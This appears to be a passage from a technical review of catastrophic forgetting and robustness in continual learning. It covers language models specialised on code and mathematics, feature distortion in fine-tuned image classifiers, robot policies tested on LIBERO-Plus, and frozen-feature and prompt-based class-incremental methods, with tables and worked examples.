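The mechanism matters much less when the new text uses familiar words. In the two Pythia models tested on English instructions, freezing the output layer prevented less than 3 per cent of the forgetting, while freezing the feed-forward layers prevented 28 to 40 per cent. The results for Korean instructions are harder to explain. Raising $\epsilon$ prevented about 30 per cent of the forgetting in these models, but freezing the whole output layer prevented none, even though it stops the drift entirely. This may be because freezing the layer also stops the output weights for Korean tokens from being updated, so the rest of the model has to change more.

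It is also unclear how much of the forgetting after German training this explains. The longest runs by Han and colleagues used 400 million tokens, whereas the German training used 200 billion. In a German corpus that large, many English words would appear often enough to receive some corrective updates.

### Specialising in code and mathematics

For most models, code and mathematics are a smaller shift than a new language, because web text contains plenty of both. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5 models with versions that the models' developers had trained further on code or mathematics. It used 12 multiple-choice benchmarks on subjects such as common sense, history, logic and science.

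Average accuracy can hide forgetting, because new correct answers make up for lost ones. Harmon and colleagues therefore compare the answers question by question. They count an answer as forgotten if it was right before training and wrong afterwards, and as gained if the reverse happened. Then they subtract the changes that guessing alone would produce. With $k$ options per question, and accuracies $a$ before and $b$ after training, the expected share of lucky guesses that later turn into errors is

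$$\frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-b).$$

The first factor estimates how many correct answers were lucky guesses, since a model guessing among four options is right once for every three times it is wrong. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly before training and 75 afterwards, with 15 answers forgotten and 10 gained. Accuracy falls by 5 points. Guessing accounts for about 1.7 of the forgotten answers and 1.7 of the gained ones, which leaves 13.3 forgotten and 8.3 gained.

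The correction assumes that a model either answers a question correctly every time or guesses evenly among the options. But Harmon and colleagues sampled answers with some randomness, so a model's answer can change between attempts even when it isn't guessing evenly. If it answers a question correctly 70 per cent of the time, it will be right on one attempt and wrong on the next in 21 per cent of cases, without any training in between. The count may therefore overstate forgetting.

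Even so, specialisation caused only low to moderate forgetting, spread fairly evenly across subjects. The mathematics models forgot more than the code models, and larger models forgot slightly less. The models improved little outside their speciality. The 7-billion-parameter code model showed hardly any forgetting when measured the usual way, by the drop in average accuracy, but a moderate amount when forgetting was counted question by question.

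Harmon and colleagues credit current training methods but do not test which part of them helps. Replay is one likely reason, because the developers of Qwen2.5-Coder kept general text in the training data. Another likely reason is familiarity, since the original model could already write code and solve mathematical problems. The comparison can't separate these explanations because it used finished public models rather than controlled experiments.

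The result also depends on how the researchers asked the questions. They gave the models a few worked examples to show the answer format. When they instead used a chat format without examples, the same specialised models seemed to forget a great deal. The code models often put program code after or around their answers, which made the answers hard to extract. So the models still had much of the knowledge they seemed to have lost, but failed to give it in the expected form.

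In *Continual Pre-Training Mitigates Forgetting in Language and Vision* (2022), Cossu, Tuytelaars and colleagues reduced this problem by retraining the model before each test. They trained RoBERTa, an older language model, on scientific abstracts in five stages without replay, then fine-tuned it to classify the sentiment of tweets. Its accuracy was 92.9 per cent, compared with 93.4 per cent for a model that had not been trained on the abstracts. This shows that the model kept the features it needed for the task, but a model used without retraining may lose more accuracy.

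At other stages of training, Harmon and colleagues found that teaching a model to follow instructions mostly caused low to moderate forgetting, with more on questions about culture and general knowledge, but clearly improved mathematics. Further training on small sets of worked reasoning changed little. Large sets had mixed effects, and models trained on a narrow set of coding problems forgot the most. Averaging Qwen2.5-Coder's weights with those of the original model, which is sometimes proposed as a remedy for forgetting, made the model worse.

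### Recasting new problems as familiar ones

Most remedies for forgetting either limit how much the model changes or replay old material. In *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting*, Zijie Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) instead try to make new material resemble more closely what the model can already do. Before each stage of training, the model reads the solution to each new problem and summarises the procedure, leaving out details specific to the subject. For an equation, the summary might be to rewrite the relation, isolate the variable, solve, and check the result. The system finds the closest procedure in a library, which starts with a set of general skills, and adds that procedure to the prompt. The model then trains on the original solution as usual, and it receives no procedures when tested.

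They measure forgetting by the forgetting gap, which is a task's best score since the model learned it minus its final score. They average this over all tasks except the last. In the earlier three-task example explaining NBT, the average gap is 0.25, nearly twice the NBT. Unlike NBT, the forgetting gap cannot be negative.

They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on four subjects from a set of competition mathematics problems: algebra, counting and probability, geometry, and intermediate algebra. The results, in per cent or percentage points, were:

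| | Final average on the four subjects | Forgetting gap | Five general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 26.3 | | 74.8 |
| Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning | 20.0 | 42.4 | 58.9 |
| Qwen, recasting | 25.1 | 7.1 | 72.1 |
| Llama before training | 8.7 | | 74.3 |
| Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | 20.3 | 4.4 | 69.3 |
| Llama, recasting | 22.8 | 4.1 | 72.3 |

Recasting cut Qwen's forgetting gap from 42.4 to 7.1 points, but the recast model also had far less to forget. Its best scores on the first three subjects averaged only 35.6 per cent, compared with 64.4 per cent under ordinary fine-tuning (calculated by adding each gap to the final scores). Zijie Liu and colleagues tested whether weaker training could explain the result by stopping ordinary fine-tuning early. This preserved more of the earlier subjects, but the model then did badly on the last one. Even so, Qwen was slightly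 worse at these subjects after the whole sequence than before it with both methods. Llama did learn, and recasting raised its final scores but hardly changed how much it forgot.

The method worked better on three software-agent tasks learned by reinforcement learning: household chores in a text game, online shopping, and answering questions with a search engine. Qwen's average success rate rose from 38.8 to 78.8 per cent with recasting and to 73.0 per cent without it. There was little forgetting to prevent, since the forgetting gap was only 1.5 points without recasting, compared with 0.8 points with it.

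These tasks were probably not outside the models' pre-training data. Zijie Liu and colleagues define a new domain as one that may differ from that data, so a domain can count as new even if it doesn't differ. The mathematics problems had been public since 2021, years before either model came out, and ordinary algebra is common on the web. Before training, Qwen solved 45 per cent of the algebra problems and completed 43 per cent of the shopping tasks. The experiment is therefore better evidence about moving between partly familiar subjects than about learning unfamiliar ones. The method also depends on finding a known procedure that fits the new problem, and a truly unfamiliar task may not have one.

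## How learned tasks stop working under changed conditions

A model can keep a skill under the original training conditions but fail at the same task when the lighting, camera position or image style changes. Researchers studied this problem first in image classifiers and later in robots, and an early theory explains how fine-tuning can cause it even when the pre-trained features are good.

### Feature distortion

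An image classifier has a large network that turns an image into features and a small output layer that turns the features into an answer. For a new task, developers can train only the output layer or fine-tune both parts. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, found that, compared with training only the output layer, full fine-tuning usually gives better accuracy on images like the training images but worse accuracy on images that differ a lot from them.

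They explain this with a linear model that is simple enough to analyse exactly. The features of an input $x$ are $Bx$, and the output is $v^\top Bx$. Pre-training supplies the matrix $B$, while the output layer $v$ starts at zero or at random values. If the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $y$ contains the correct outputs, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $B$ is

$$\nabla_B L = 2\,v\,(XB^\top v - y)^\top X.$$

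If the training data do not cover a direction $u$, so that $Xu = 0$, the gradient in that direction is zero and training leaves the features $Bu$ unchanged. But the output layer applies to every input. Training adjusts it to suit the features that have changed, so it then fits the unchanged features badly. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

A small example shows the effect. Suppose the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$, and pre-training has produced the single feature $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$. This feature is already perfect. The output layer multiplies it by one number, $v$, which starts at 0. In all the training examples $x_2$ is 0, so training only needs to make $v b_1$ equal 1. With very small steps, full fine-tuning raises $v$ and $b_1$ together and keeps $b_1^2 - v^2$ constant, which determines where they stop:

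| Training method | $v$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | Output for $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$ | Output for $x_1=0$, $x_2=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Output layer first, then everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The correct output is 1 in both columns, so full fine-tuning fits the training data perfectly but is wrong by a fifth in the direction missing from that data. Training the output layer first avoids this because $v$ has already reached 1 when full fine-tuning begins, so no error remains and $b_1$ does not change. With real, imperfect features, full fine-tuning still has some error to correct, but less than it would with an untrained output layer.

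Kumar and colleagues prove that, if the pre-trained features are good enough, full fine-tuning from a random output layer produces errors throughout training on inputs outside the directions covered by the training data. Stopping early therefore doesn't prevent these errors. Their proof that training the output layer first helps covers only perfect features. The theory assumes that the pre-trained features suit both the training images and the changed ones, so it applies to changed conditions, not unfamiliar tasks.

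They also tested ten shifts in real images. In one, the classifier learned from sketches and had to recognise photographs, clip art and paintings of the same things. In another, it learned from satellite images of North America and had to classify images of Africa and Europe. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Training method | Like the training images | Changed images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
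| Output layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Output layer first, then everything | 85.7 | 68.9 |

On changed images, full fine-tuning did better than training the output layer alone in only two of the ten cases. In both, the test images had been collected to resemble the training set closely. Even when the researchers used the changed images to choose the learning rate and stopping point, full fine-tuning reached 61.3 per cent, compared with 67.1 per cent for training the output layer alone.

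The evidence for the mechanism is weaker. On a set of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features of images like the training images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of changed images by 0.0167. The features of changed images moved less, as predicted, but in the linear model, features do not move at all in directions the training data does not cover. Training the output layer first reduced both distances to about a twentieth, so it may help mainly by making features move less overall.

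### Larger losses after larger pre-training

These results date from 2022, and later work found a case where training the output layer first hardly helps. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) built ImageNet-RIB, a benchmark made from eight variants of the ImageNet photographs, including sketches, cartoons, distorted images and objects seen from unusual angles. They fine-tuned a model on one variant, measured the change in its accuracy on the other seven, and repeated this for each variant. The table gives average results for vision transformers of the same size. The last four columns show the change in percentage points.

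| Pre-training data | Accuracy before, % | Full fine-tuning | Output layer first | Weights averaged with the original | Output layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, over 1 million images | 42.7 | +1.3 | +2.3 | +3.6 | +0.7 |
| ImageNet-21K, 14 million | 57.8 | −5.5 | −2.6 | +1.7 | −0.3 |
| LAION-2B, 2 billion | 61.5 | −38.1 | −37.1 | −21.6 | −2.0 |

The model with the most pre-training data was the most robust before full fine-tuning but the least robust afterwards, with 23.4 per cent accuracy compared with 44.0 per cent for the ImageNet-1K model. Its higher starting point does not fully explain the drop, because the ImageNet-21K model started almost as high and lost far less accuracy.

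Feature distortion from a random output layer cannot be the main cause here either, because Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned models already trained on ImageNet-1K and kept the trained output layer. The training settings mattered much more. With a different optimiser and a learning rate of 0.00001, the LAION-2B model lost 4.8 points instead of 38.1, although it and a similar model from OpenAI remained the two least robust of their size.

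These models also differ in how they were trained, not only in the amount of pre-training data. The LAION-2B and OpenAI models were first trained with CLIP, a method that teaches a model to match images with captions, whereas the others learned only from category labels. None of the label-trained models collapsed in this way. Among CLIP models of one smaller design, however, the loss of robustness grew with the amount of data, from 7.3 points with LAION-100M to 23.8 with LAION-400M and 33.0 with LAION-2B. It was also greater when there were few images to fine-tune on. The evidence therefore supports the claim that CLIP models with more pre-training can lose more robustness when fine-tuned on a small dataset, but it doesn't show that broad pre-training makes models fragile in general.

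### Seven ways to change a robot's task

For robots, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, made 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks by changing one of seven conditions in each. They tested openly available policies that already did well on the original tasks. The success rates for two of them, in per cent, were:

| What changes | Examples | Pi0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original tasks | 94.2 | 97.1 |
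| Camera | Further away, off to one side or slightly turned | 13.8 | 56.4 |
| Robot's starting position | Different joint angles | 6.0 | 31.9 |
| Instruction | Longer wording or indirect descriptions of objects | 58.8 | 79.5 |
| Light | New colour, direction or shadows | 85.0 | 88.7 |
| Background | New wall or table surface | 81.4 | 93.3 |
| Image quality | Blur and other noise | 79.0 | 75.8 |
| Object layout | Extra objects, or the target in a new place | 68.9 | 74.2 |
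| All variants | | 53.6 | 69.6 |

The fairly good results for new wording are misleading, because OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the grocery tasks with no instruction. It could infer the task from the scene. When Fei and colleagues changed both the goal and the instruction to involve another object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the policy tended to carry on with the original task. Several policies performed well with extra objects in the scene but failed much more often when the target object moved, which suggests that they had partly memorised where to reach.

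Combined changes reduced success more than their separate effects predict. For example, if two changes each halve OpenVLA-OFT's success rate, the measured interactions imply that both together would leave less than a quarter of the original rate.

More varied training data can help. Fei and colleagues trained one version of OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 recordings of successful attempts in varied scenes, and its success rate across the variants rose from 67.9 to 79.5 per cent. The rate was 92.8 per cent with new camera positions, but still only 30.3 per cent with new starting positions for the robot.

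Newer policies are much less fragile than Pi0. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 per cent on LIBERO-Plus for its own policy, 2.1 points above Pi0.5. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a policy called ABot-M0 scored 96.75 per cent on the original tasks and 80.03 per cent on the variants, which it had not been trained on. Both results are for finished policies, so they don't show how robustness changes as a policy continues to learn.

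### Stable in the original scenes, lost in changed ones

Ruiz and colleagues tested this with Pi0, using the same 20 per cent replay as Huihan Liu and colleagues, who had found near-zero forgetting. After the policy learned each of the ten tasks in a group, they tested it on every task it had learned so far, in both the original scenes and the LIBERO-Plus variants, so they could calculate NBT separately for normal and changed conditions.

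| Group of tasks | Success when learned, normal | Success when learned, changed | NBT, normal | NBT, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing bowls | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.026 | 0.40 |
| Groceries | 0.91 | 0.64 | −0.005 | 0.48 |
| Changing goals | 0.72 | 0.47 | −0.017 | 0.42 |
| LIBERO-10 | 0.56 | 0.18 | −0.036 | 0.16 |

This table shows two separate losses. The first is present as soon as the policy has learned a task, when success is lower in the changed scenes than in the original ones by 0.27 for the bowls and the groceries, 0.25 for the changing goals and 0.38 for LIBERO-10. Later tasks cannot have caused this loss, since the policy has not yet trained on them. The NBT for changed conditions measures the second loss, which comes as the policy trains on later tasks. There was almost no such loss in the original scenes, but in the changed scenes success on a task often fell to about zero after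 only one or two more tasks.

LIBERO-10 has the lowest NBT, 0.16, because its success rate under changed conditions was only 0.18 before later training. A success rate cannot fall below zero, and the last of the ten tasks adds nothing to NBT. If success was roughly equal across tasks, the highest possible NBT for LIBERO-10 is therefore nine-tenths of 0.18, or 0.162, which means the policy lost nearly all of its success there. By the same calculation, it lost nearly all of its success on the changing goals and about 85 per cent of it on the bowls and groceries, so LIBERO-10 is one of the two worst cases in relative terms.

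The initial loss depended on the kind of change. New lighting did the least harm on average, and success with the bowls was slightly higher under it, at 0.86. New robot starting positions did the most harm on the bowls and groceries, while new camera positions did the most harm on LIBERO-10. On the tasks with changing goals, new wording and new starting positions were about equally harmful, and new wording lowered success just after learning from 0.72 to 0.25. All ten of those tasks share the same scene, so the robot can identify the task only from the instruction.

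In contrast, the later loss followed a similar course for every kind of change. With the bowls and groceries, a few old tasks still worked at certain points in the sequence, and they tended to be the same tasks at the same points whether the camera, the light or the wording was different. The average correlation between the success patterns for any two kinds of change was 0.73 for the bowls and 0.82 for the groceries. These correlations hardly changed when Ruiz and colleagues controlled for how well each task was working in its original scene. This suggests a common cause inside the policy rather than a separate weakness for each kind of change. For the other two groups, success was too close to zero to reveal any pattern.

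One possible cause is that the policy falls back on whatever it learned most recently in an unfamiliar scene, but the study did not test this. *Beyond Expert Replay* found that old instructions can trigger newer goals when the replay buffer is small. A policy that does this would almost always fail on the tasks with changing goals, but it might sometimes succeed on the bowl tasks, which all require similar movements. Recordings of the failed attempts could show whether this happens.

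The linear example also shows why a task can stay stable in replayed scenes but fail in scenes the buffer leaves out. Replaying the original examples only requires $v b_1$ to stay at 1. If a later task raises $v$ to 2 and replay compensates by lowering $b_1$ to 0.5, the output for $x_1$ is still correct, but the output for $x_2$ is now 2 instead of 1. Nobody has shown that this happens in Pi0, whose parts are far from linear.

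### What changes inside the policy

Ruiz and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing Pi0's internal representations at three places: after the vision encoder, after the part that combines images and language, and in the action module. To measure drift, they fed the same recorded frames to two versions of the policy, one saved just after it learned a task and one from later in training. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the two versions' representations of the frames, with the average subtracted from each column, the similarity measure is

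$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In effect, CKA (centred kernel alignment) measures how similar each pair of frames is in the earlier version's representations and in the later version's, then compares the two sets of similarities. It is 1 if the pattern is identical and lower if the representations have drifted.

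In the original scenes, drift was small at all three places. In the changed scenes, the vision encoder drifted by nearly the same amount as in the original ones, with a difference of at most 0.02. The combined image and language representation drifted slightly but consistently more. The action module drifted most, though its results varied a lot from task to task. The amount of drift followed a similar pattern across the seven kinds of change, with average correlations between 0.64 and 0.84, even for the two groups of tasks where success had collapsed completely.

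The frames from the original scenes and those from the changed scenes were recorded by different versions of the policy, so some of the extra drift may reflect differences between the recordings. CKA also ignores rotations, so it would still be 1 if training rotated all the representations in the same way, even though a later layer fitted to the old directions would process them incorrectly.

An earlier experiment also suggests caution about where the damage lies. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Huihan Liu and colleagues took Pi0 just after it had learned a task and replaced one part with the version from after it had learned the next task. Replacing the vision and language part reduced success more than replacing the action module, so a part that drifts less may still do more harm. The two results can both be true,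 because this experiment used a very small replay buffer and tested only the original scenes.

Linear probes test more directly whether a model's representation still contains useful information. A linear probe is a simple regression that predicts some fact from the model's frozen representation. Ruiz and colleagues tried to predict the positions of the robot's gripper and the object it was handling. They tested probes fitted on the original scenes on both the original and changed scenes, and they also fitted a new probe on the changed scenes.

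Suppose a feature matches an object's position exactly in the original scenes but is 10 centimetres too high after the camera moves. A probe fitted on the original scenes will then be wrong by 10 centimetres every time. The feature still contains all the information needed to recover the position, so a new probe that subtracts 10 centimetres would be perfect.

Probes carried over from the original scenes gave the worst of the three results in 96.6 per cent of cases for the gripper's position and 92.9 per cent for the object's. For the object, their median $R^2$ was −1.32 in the combined image and language representation and −3.33 in the action module. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative value is worse than always guessing the average position. New probes fitted on the changed scenes recovered much, but not all, of the accuracy. Ruiz and colleagues conclude that the policy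 still represents the relevant information, but in a form that the parts trained on the original scenes cannot use.

This is plausible, but the probes don't establish that misreading caused the later collapse. A probe usually does worse on new data than one fitted to that data, so the ranking alone is weak evidence. The very low scores are more informative, but the regression had no penalty on large weights, which can produce extreme errors on unfamiliar inputs. More importantly, the mismatch was already common when the policy had just learned a task. Each group has 55 combinations of a task and a version of the policy that has learned it, and in ten of them the task is new. So few of the 55 lack the mismatch that most of those ten must show it, yet the policy often still succeeded in the changed scenes at that point. The mismatch could explain the collapse only if it grew with further training.

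### How far the result reaches

Ruiz and colleagues tested only Pi0, in simulation, and trained it once for each group of tasks. Most of their success rates are based on 30 to 50 scenes, but a few are based on as few as four. The collapse in performance is too large and too consistent to be explained by the small number of scenes.

A more serious gap is that they did not train Pi0 on all ten tasks at once and test it in the same way. That comparison would show how much of the loss comes from learning in sequence. As a rough substitute, the openly available Pi0 that Fei and colleagues tested succeeded in 53.6 per cent of the variants, far more often than the sequentially trained Pi0 did on its older tasks. This suggests that learning in sequence caused much of the loss, but the two versions also trained on different amounts of data.

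The replay buffer held only original scenes, so replay did not train the policy to preserve its behaviour in others. Adding a few examples with different cameras or starting positions might prevent much of the loss, given how much varied data helped OpenVLA-OFT. This would be simple to test, but the added examples would protect only against changes that someone had anticipated.

The changed scenes are also new only relative to the LIBERO demonstrations. Before this experiment, Pi0 had trained on large sets of robot recordings, which may well have included similar camera angles and lighting. The result therefore applies to learned tasks under changed conditions and does not show how much a policy forgets when the tasks themselves are unfamiliar. If pre-training did cover such variations, the policy lost robustness that it could previously have used.

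### Why reinforcement learning seemed to preserve generalisation

The collapse does not necessarily contradict the results of Hu and colleagues, whose policies kept or improved their zero-shot success on held-out tasks while learning others by reinforcement learning. Those held-out tasks were new but of a familiar kind, and the policies attempted them under the usual conditions, whereas Ruiz and colleagues tested old tasks under new conditions. A policy could do well on the first test and badly on the second if, for example, it learned to pick up a bowl from a new place on the table but still depended on a fixed camera.

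The training method probably matters as well. Hu and colleagues' model lost almost all of its success on held-out tasks when it was trained with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Ruiz and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning throughout, but with replay, which the failed run lacked. Reinforcement learning exposes a policy to the results of its own mistakes, such as an arm in an awkward position, which expert demonstrations rarely show. That might help the policy handle new starting positions but would not show it new camera angles.

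Little evidence suggests that reinforcement learning alone makes a policy robust. RIPT-VLA, which was trained with reinforcement learning, succeeded in 68.4 per cent of the LIBERO-Plus variants, about the same as OpenVLA-OFT's 69.6 per cent. Neither policy had learned a long sequence of tasks, so over such a sequence reinforcement learning might still preserve robustness that supervised fine-tuning would destroy.

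The models and their prior training also differed. Pi0 probably changed more, because it had no earlier training on the LIBERO tasks. Hu and colleagues used OpenVLA-OFT in most of their experiments, and it performs better than Pi0 with new cameras and starting positions. They also report that policies with Pi0's type of action module often need tighter limits on training, such as a lower LoRA rank, and suggest that these policies drift more easily.

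Testing the policies from Hu and colleagues on LIBERO-Plus after each task would help distinguish between some of these explanations. If success in the changed scenes stayed steady, the training method or the starting point would likely explain the difference. If success fell sharply, their zero-shot results would reflect an easier test.

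## Learning tasks that the pre-trained model cannot yet do

The robot policies in the last experiments learned their tasks and then forgot them. A model can also fail to learn a task in the first place, which NBT does not measure. Many methods prevent forgetting by limiting what training can change, but an unfamiliar task may require changes that these methods block.

### Class averages over frozen features

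The strictest limit is to change no weights at all. Comparing each image with the average features of each class, which serves as a test of how familiar an image task is, also works as a complete method for continual learning. Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Class-Incremental Learning with Pre-Trained Models*, call it SimpleCIL. If $\phi(x)$ is the frozen network's feature vector for image $x$, and class $c$ has $n_c$ training images, the method stores

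$$p_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\phi(x_i)$$

and gives a new image the class whose average has the highest cosine similarity with the image's features. Learning a class means storing one more vector, with no gradient training.

Learning later classes cannot change the stored averages, so the method forgets almost nothing, and the order of the tasks does not affect the final result. The method can still reassign some images from an old class to a new one. If the averages for cats and dogs are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), it classifies an image with features (0.7, 0.5) as a cat, because the cosine is 0.87 for cats and 0.67 for dogs. If it then learns a fox class with an average of (0.6, 0.6), it classifies the same image as a fox, with a cosine of 0.99. The average for cats hasn't changed, and a network that learned all three classes at once would also have to distinguish cats from foxes.

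The method works only if the frozen features separate the new classes. For example, if pre-training did not require a network to distinguish healthy retinas from diseased ones, it may give both nearly the same vector. More labelled images would then make the average vector for each class more precise, but the two averages would still be nearly identical.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method with a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet21k and stored no old images. The table shows the percentage accuracy over all classes at the end of each stream. The last column shows the best of five versions of a method that adapts the network only on the first task.

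| Dataset | Full fine-tuning on each task | Frozen class averages | Adapted on the first task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 20.2 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| CUB (bird species) | 14.0 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions) | 10.8 | 54.6 | 64.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 11.0 | 49.4 | 51.5 |
| ObjectNet | 8.7 | 53.6 | 56.6 |
| OmniBenchmark | 10.6 | 73.2 | 74.5 |
| VTAB | 21.3 | 84.4 | 85.4 |

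Classifying with averages of the frozen model's features beat full fine-tuning by at least 38 points on every dataset. In a separate run on CIFAR-100, full fine-tuning learned the newest classes better but forgot the older ones.

Zhou and colleagues chose the last four datasets because older benchmarks overlap with the pre-training data, and they consider these four far from ImageNet. Frozen features do much worse on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which contain images that ImageNet models often misclassify. But the same features reach 84.4 per cent on VTAB, so they already separate most of its classes. VTAB is also easier because it has only 50 classes here, compared with 200 each in ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. A dataset's origin is therefore a poor guide to whether the network can learn it without changing.

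### Adapting once and then freezing

APER, the method in the last column, trains the network on the first task, either in full or through small added parts. It then joins the adapted network's feature vector to the original one, which increases the number of features from 768 to 1,536. Both networks then stay frozen, and APER stores the average of these longer vectors for each class. When CIFAR-100 was split into ten tasks, adapting the network on the first task alone gave higher final accuracy than adapting it on later tasks as well. Each further change to the network makes the stored averages out of date, and they cannot be recomputed without the old images.

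The gains over frozen averages do not consistently increase with a dataset's distance from ImageNet. The largest gain was 9.8 points on ImageNet-R, and the next was 3.9 points on CIFAR-100, while ImageNet-A gained only 2.0. A likely reason is that training on the first task teaches the network the general look of the images in the stream. Learning to recognize drawings in the first few classes of ImageNet-R should help with drawings in later classes. The images in ImageNet-A have less in common, so training on the first few classes helps less with the rest.

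First-task adaptation therefore has a weakness if the data shift again after that task. On VTAB, which combines five different datasets, four of the five adapted versions ended below the frozen baseline, one of them by only 0.03 points. The results varied more on Office-Home, where the same 65 kinds of object appear in four domains: art, clip art, product images and ordinary photographs. The frozen baseline averaged 75.9 per cent. Two adapted versions did better, at 83.1 and 77.5 per cent, but the other three fell to between 61 and 64 per cent. Zhou and colleagues write that the frozen baseline guarantees a lower bound, but this is true only if the adaptation changes nothing, because the adapted half of the vector takes part in every comparison and can outweigh good original features. They acknowledge that large domain gaps within the stream are a problem for the method, although on another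 such stream, made from DomainNet, all five adapted versions beat the baseline.

*Dual Consolidation for Pre-Trained Model-Based Domain-Incremental Learning* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by the same group, tests what happens if the network keeps adapting. Its method, DUCT, fine-tunes a copy of the original network on each new domain and adds a scaled-down version of the copy's weight changes to one merged network. It then retrains the classifier for the current domain and uses similarities between classes to estimate how the older classifiers should change. DUCT stores no old images. The table gives final accuracy in per cent, averaged over five orderings of the domains. L2P and CODA-Prompt keep the network frozen but train small additions called prompts.

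| | DomainNet | Office-Home | CORe50 | CDDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning on each domain | 38.8 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 50.1 |
| Frozen class averages | 44.1 | 75.7 | 74.8 | 63.4 |
| L2P | 48.7 | 80.0 | 87.9 | 64.5 |
| CODA-Prompt | 60.0 | 85.1 | 91.6 | 74.2 |
| DUCT | 67.0 | 86.9 | 94.5 | 85.1 |

DomainNet has 345 kinds of object in six styles, from photographs to quick doodles, and CDDB tests whether a model can tell real images from artificial ones. On Office-Home and CORe50, freezing the network gave no advantage even over plain fine-tuning. Frozen features do badly on CDDB, and in an ablation there on a single order of the domains, most of DUCT's gain came from better features. Merging the networks, which improves the features, raised accuracy from 63.4 to 76.8 per cent, and adjusting the classifiers then raised it to 82.4 per cent.

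Doodles are the clearest example of what frozen features can lack. *Unlocking Compositional Generalization in Continual Few-Shot Learning* (2026) describes COMPOSE, which keeps a frozen network trained on natural images and stores one feature per class and domain. The paper reports that doodles were the only one of six domains on which COMPOSE trailed a rival that retrains its network. Adding a small trainable adapter did not solve the problem, even though the adapter's weights grew in every session. An adapter can only recombine what the frozen network produces, so it cannot restore details that the network never extracted.

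*Selective Backpropagation for Efficient Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) reports a similar failure in networks that were trained on 60 classes of everyday images, frozen, and then given five examples of each bird species to learn. Those networks had no broad pre-training, so their failure is weaker evidence about large pre-trained models, which did well on birds without any adaptation.

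### Prompts for frozen image models

A prompt for an image model is a small set of trainable vectors that enters the frozen network along with the image. L2P keeps a pool of prompts, each with a vector called a key. It first runs the image through the frozen network, selects the prompts whose keys are most similar to the network's output, and runs the image through again with those prompts attached. Training adjusts the selected prompts, their keys and the classifier. CODA-Prompt uses a weighted mixture of the whole pool instead of selecting a few prompts.

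Prompt-based methods can forget earlier tasks even though the network's weights never change. Zhou and colleagues explain in their survey that later tasks alter the prompts and the keys used to select them, so an old image may retrieve a changed prompt or the wrong one. The method can also come to use only a small part of the prompt pool. In the 2023 experiments, L2P ended up performing worse than class averages of the frozen model's features on six of the seven datasets. However, it performed better than the class averages on the four streams that change domain, which suggests that training some part of the model is more useful when the domain keeps changing.

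Medical images are a practical test because hospitals often cannot keep old patient data for replay. In *UniPrompt-CL*, Oh and Shin (2025) trained models on three collections of retinal images one after another, and separately on three collections of skin images. They compared one prompt pool shared by all layers with a separate pool for each layer, keeping the total number of prompts the same. The shared pool reduced forgetting from 17.2 to 7.9 points on the retinal images and from 13.7 to 4.9 on the skin images. It reduced forgetting less on Office-Home, from 14.7 to 11.4, and increased it on DomainNet, from 47.6 to 50.6.

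On DomainNet, both versions learned each new domain about equally well, but their final accuracy over all six domains was below 35 per cent. So a frozen network with trainable prompts can still forget about half of what it learned. Oh and Shin suggest that sharing works if the new domains need similar adjustments in every layer, as images from different hospitals might, but they did not measure this directly.

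Their results also include a model that appears to remember well because it learned less. DualPrompt, another prompt method, had the lowest forgetting on the skin images, at 1.2 points, but its average accuracy was only 63.7 per cent. With a stronger pre-trained network, its accuracy rose to 72.8 per cent and its forgetting rose to 7.9 points. But the stronger network lowered the accuracy of CPS-Prompt on retinal images from 76.9 to 69.2 per cent.

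A prompt method can do badly even when its features are still good. In *Residual SODAP* (2026), Oh, Bae and Shin combined the network from one stage of skin-cancer training with the classifier from another, and found that the features had held up well under prompt training but the classifier had deteriorated. This agrees with the DUCT results, in which adjusting old classifiers recovered accuracy that better features alone did not.

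### When a change of domain reduces forgetting

Changing the domain between tasks can reduce forgetting. Chen and Zhou (2025), in *Make Domain Shift a Catastrophic Forgetting Alleviator in Class-Incremental Learning*, compared ordinary streams, where each task brings new classes, with versions where each task also has its own visual style. They tested six methods on CIFAR-100 and DomainNet, and on both datasets forgetting fell for five of them. On CIFAR-100, forgetting in iCaRL, a method that replays old examples, fell from 59.4 to 26.0 points, and its average accuracy rose slightly, from 58.9 to 61.2 per cent.

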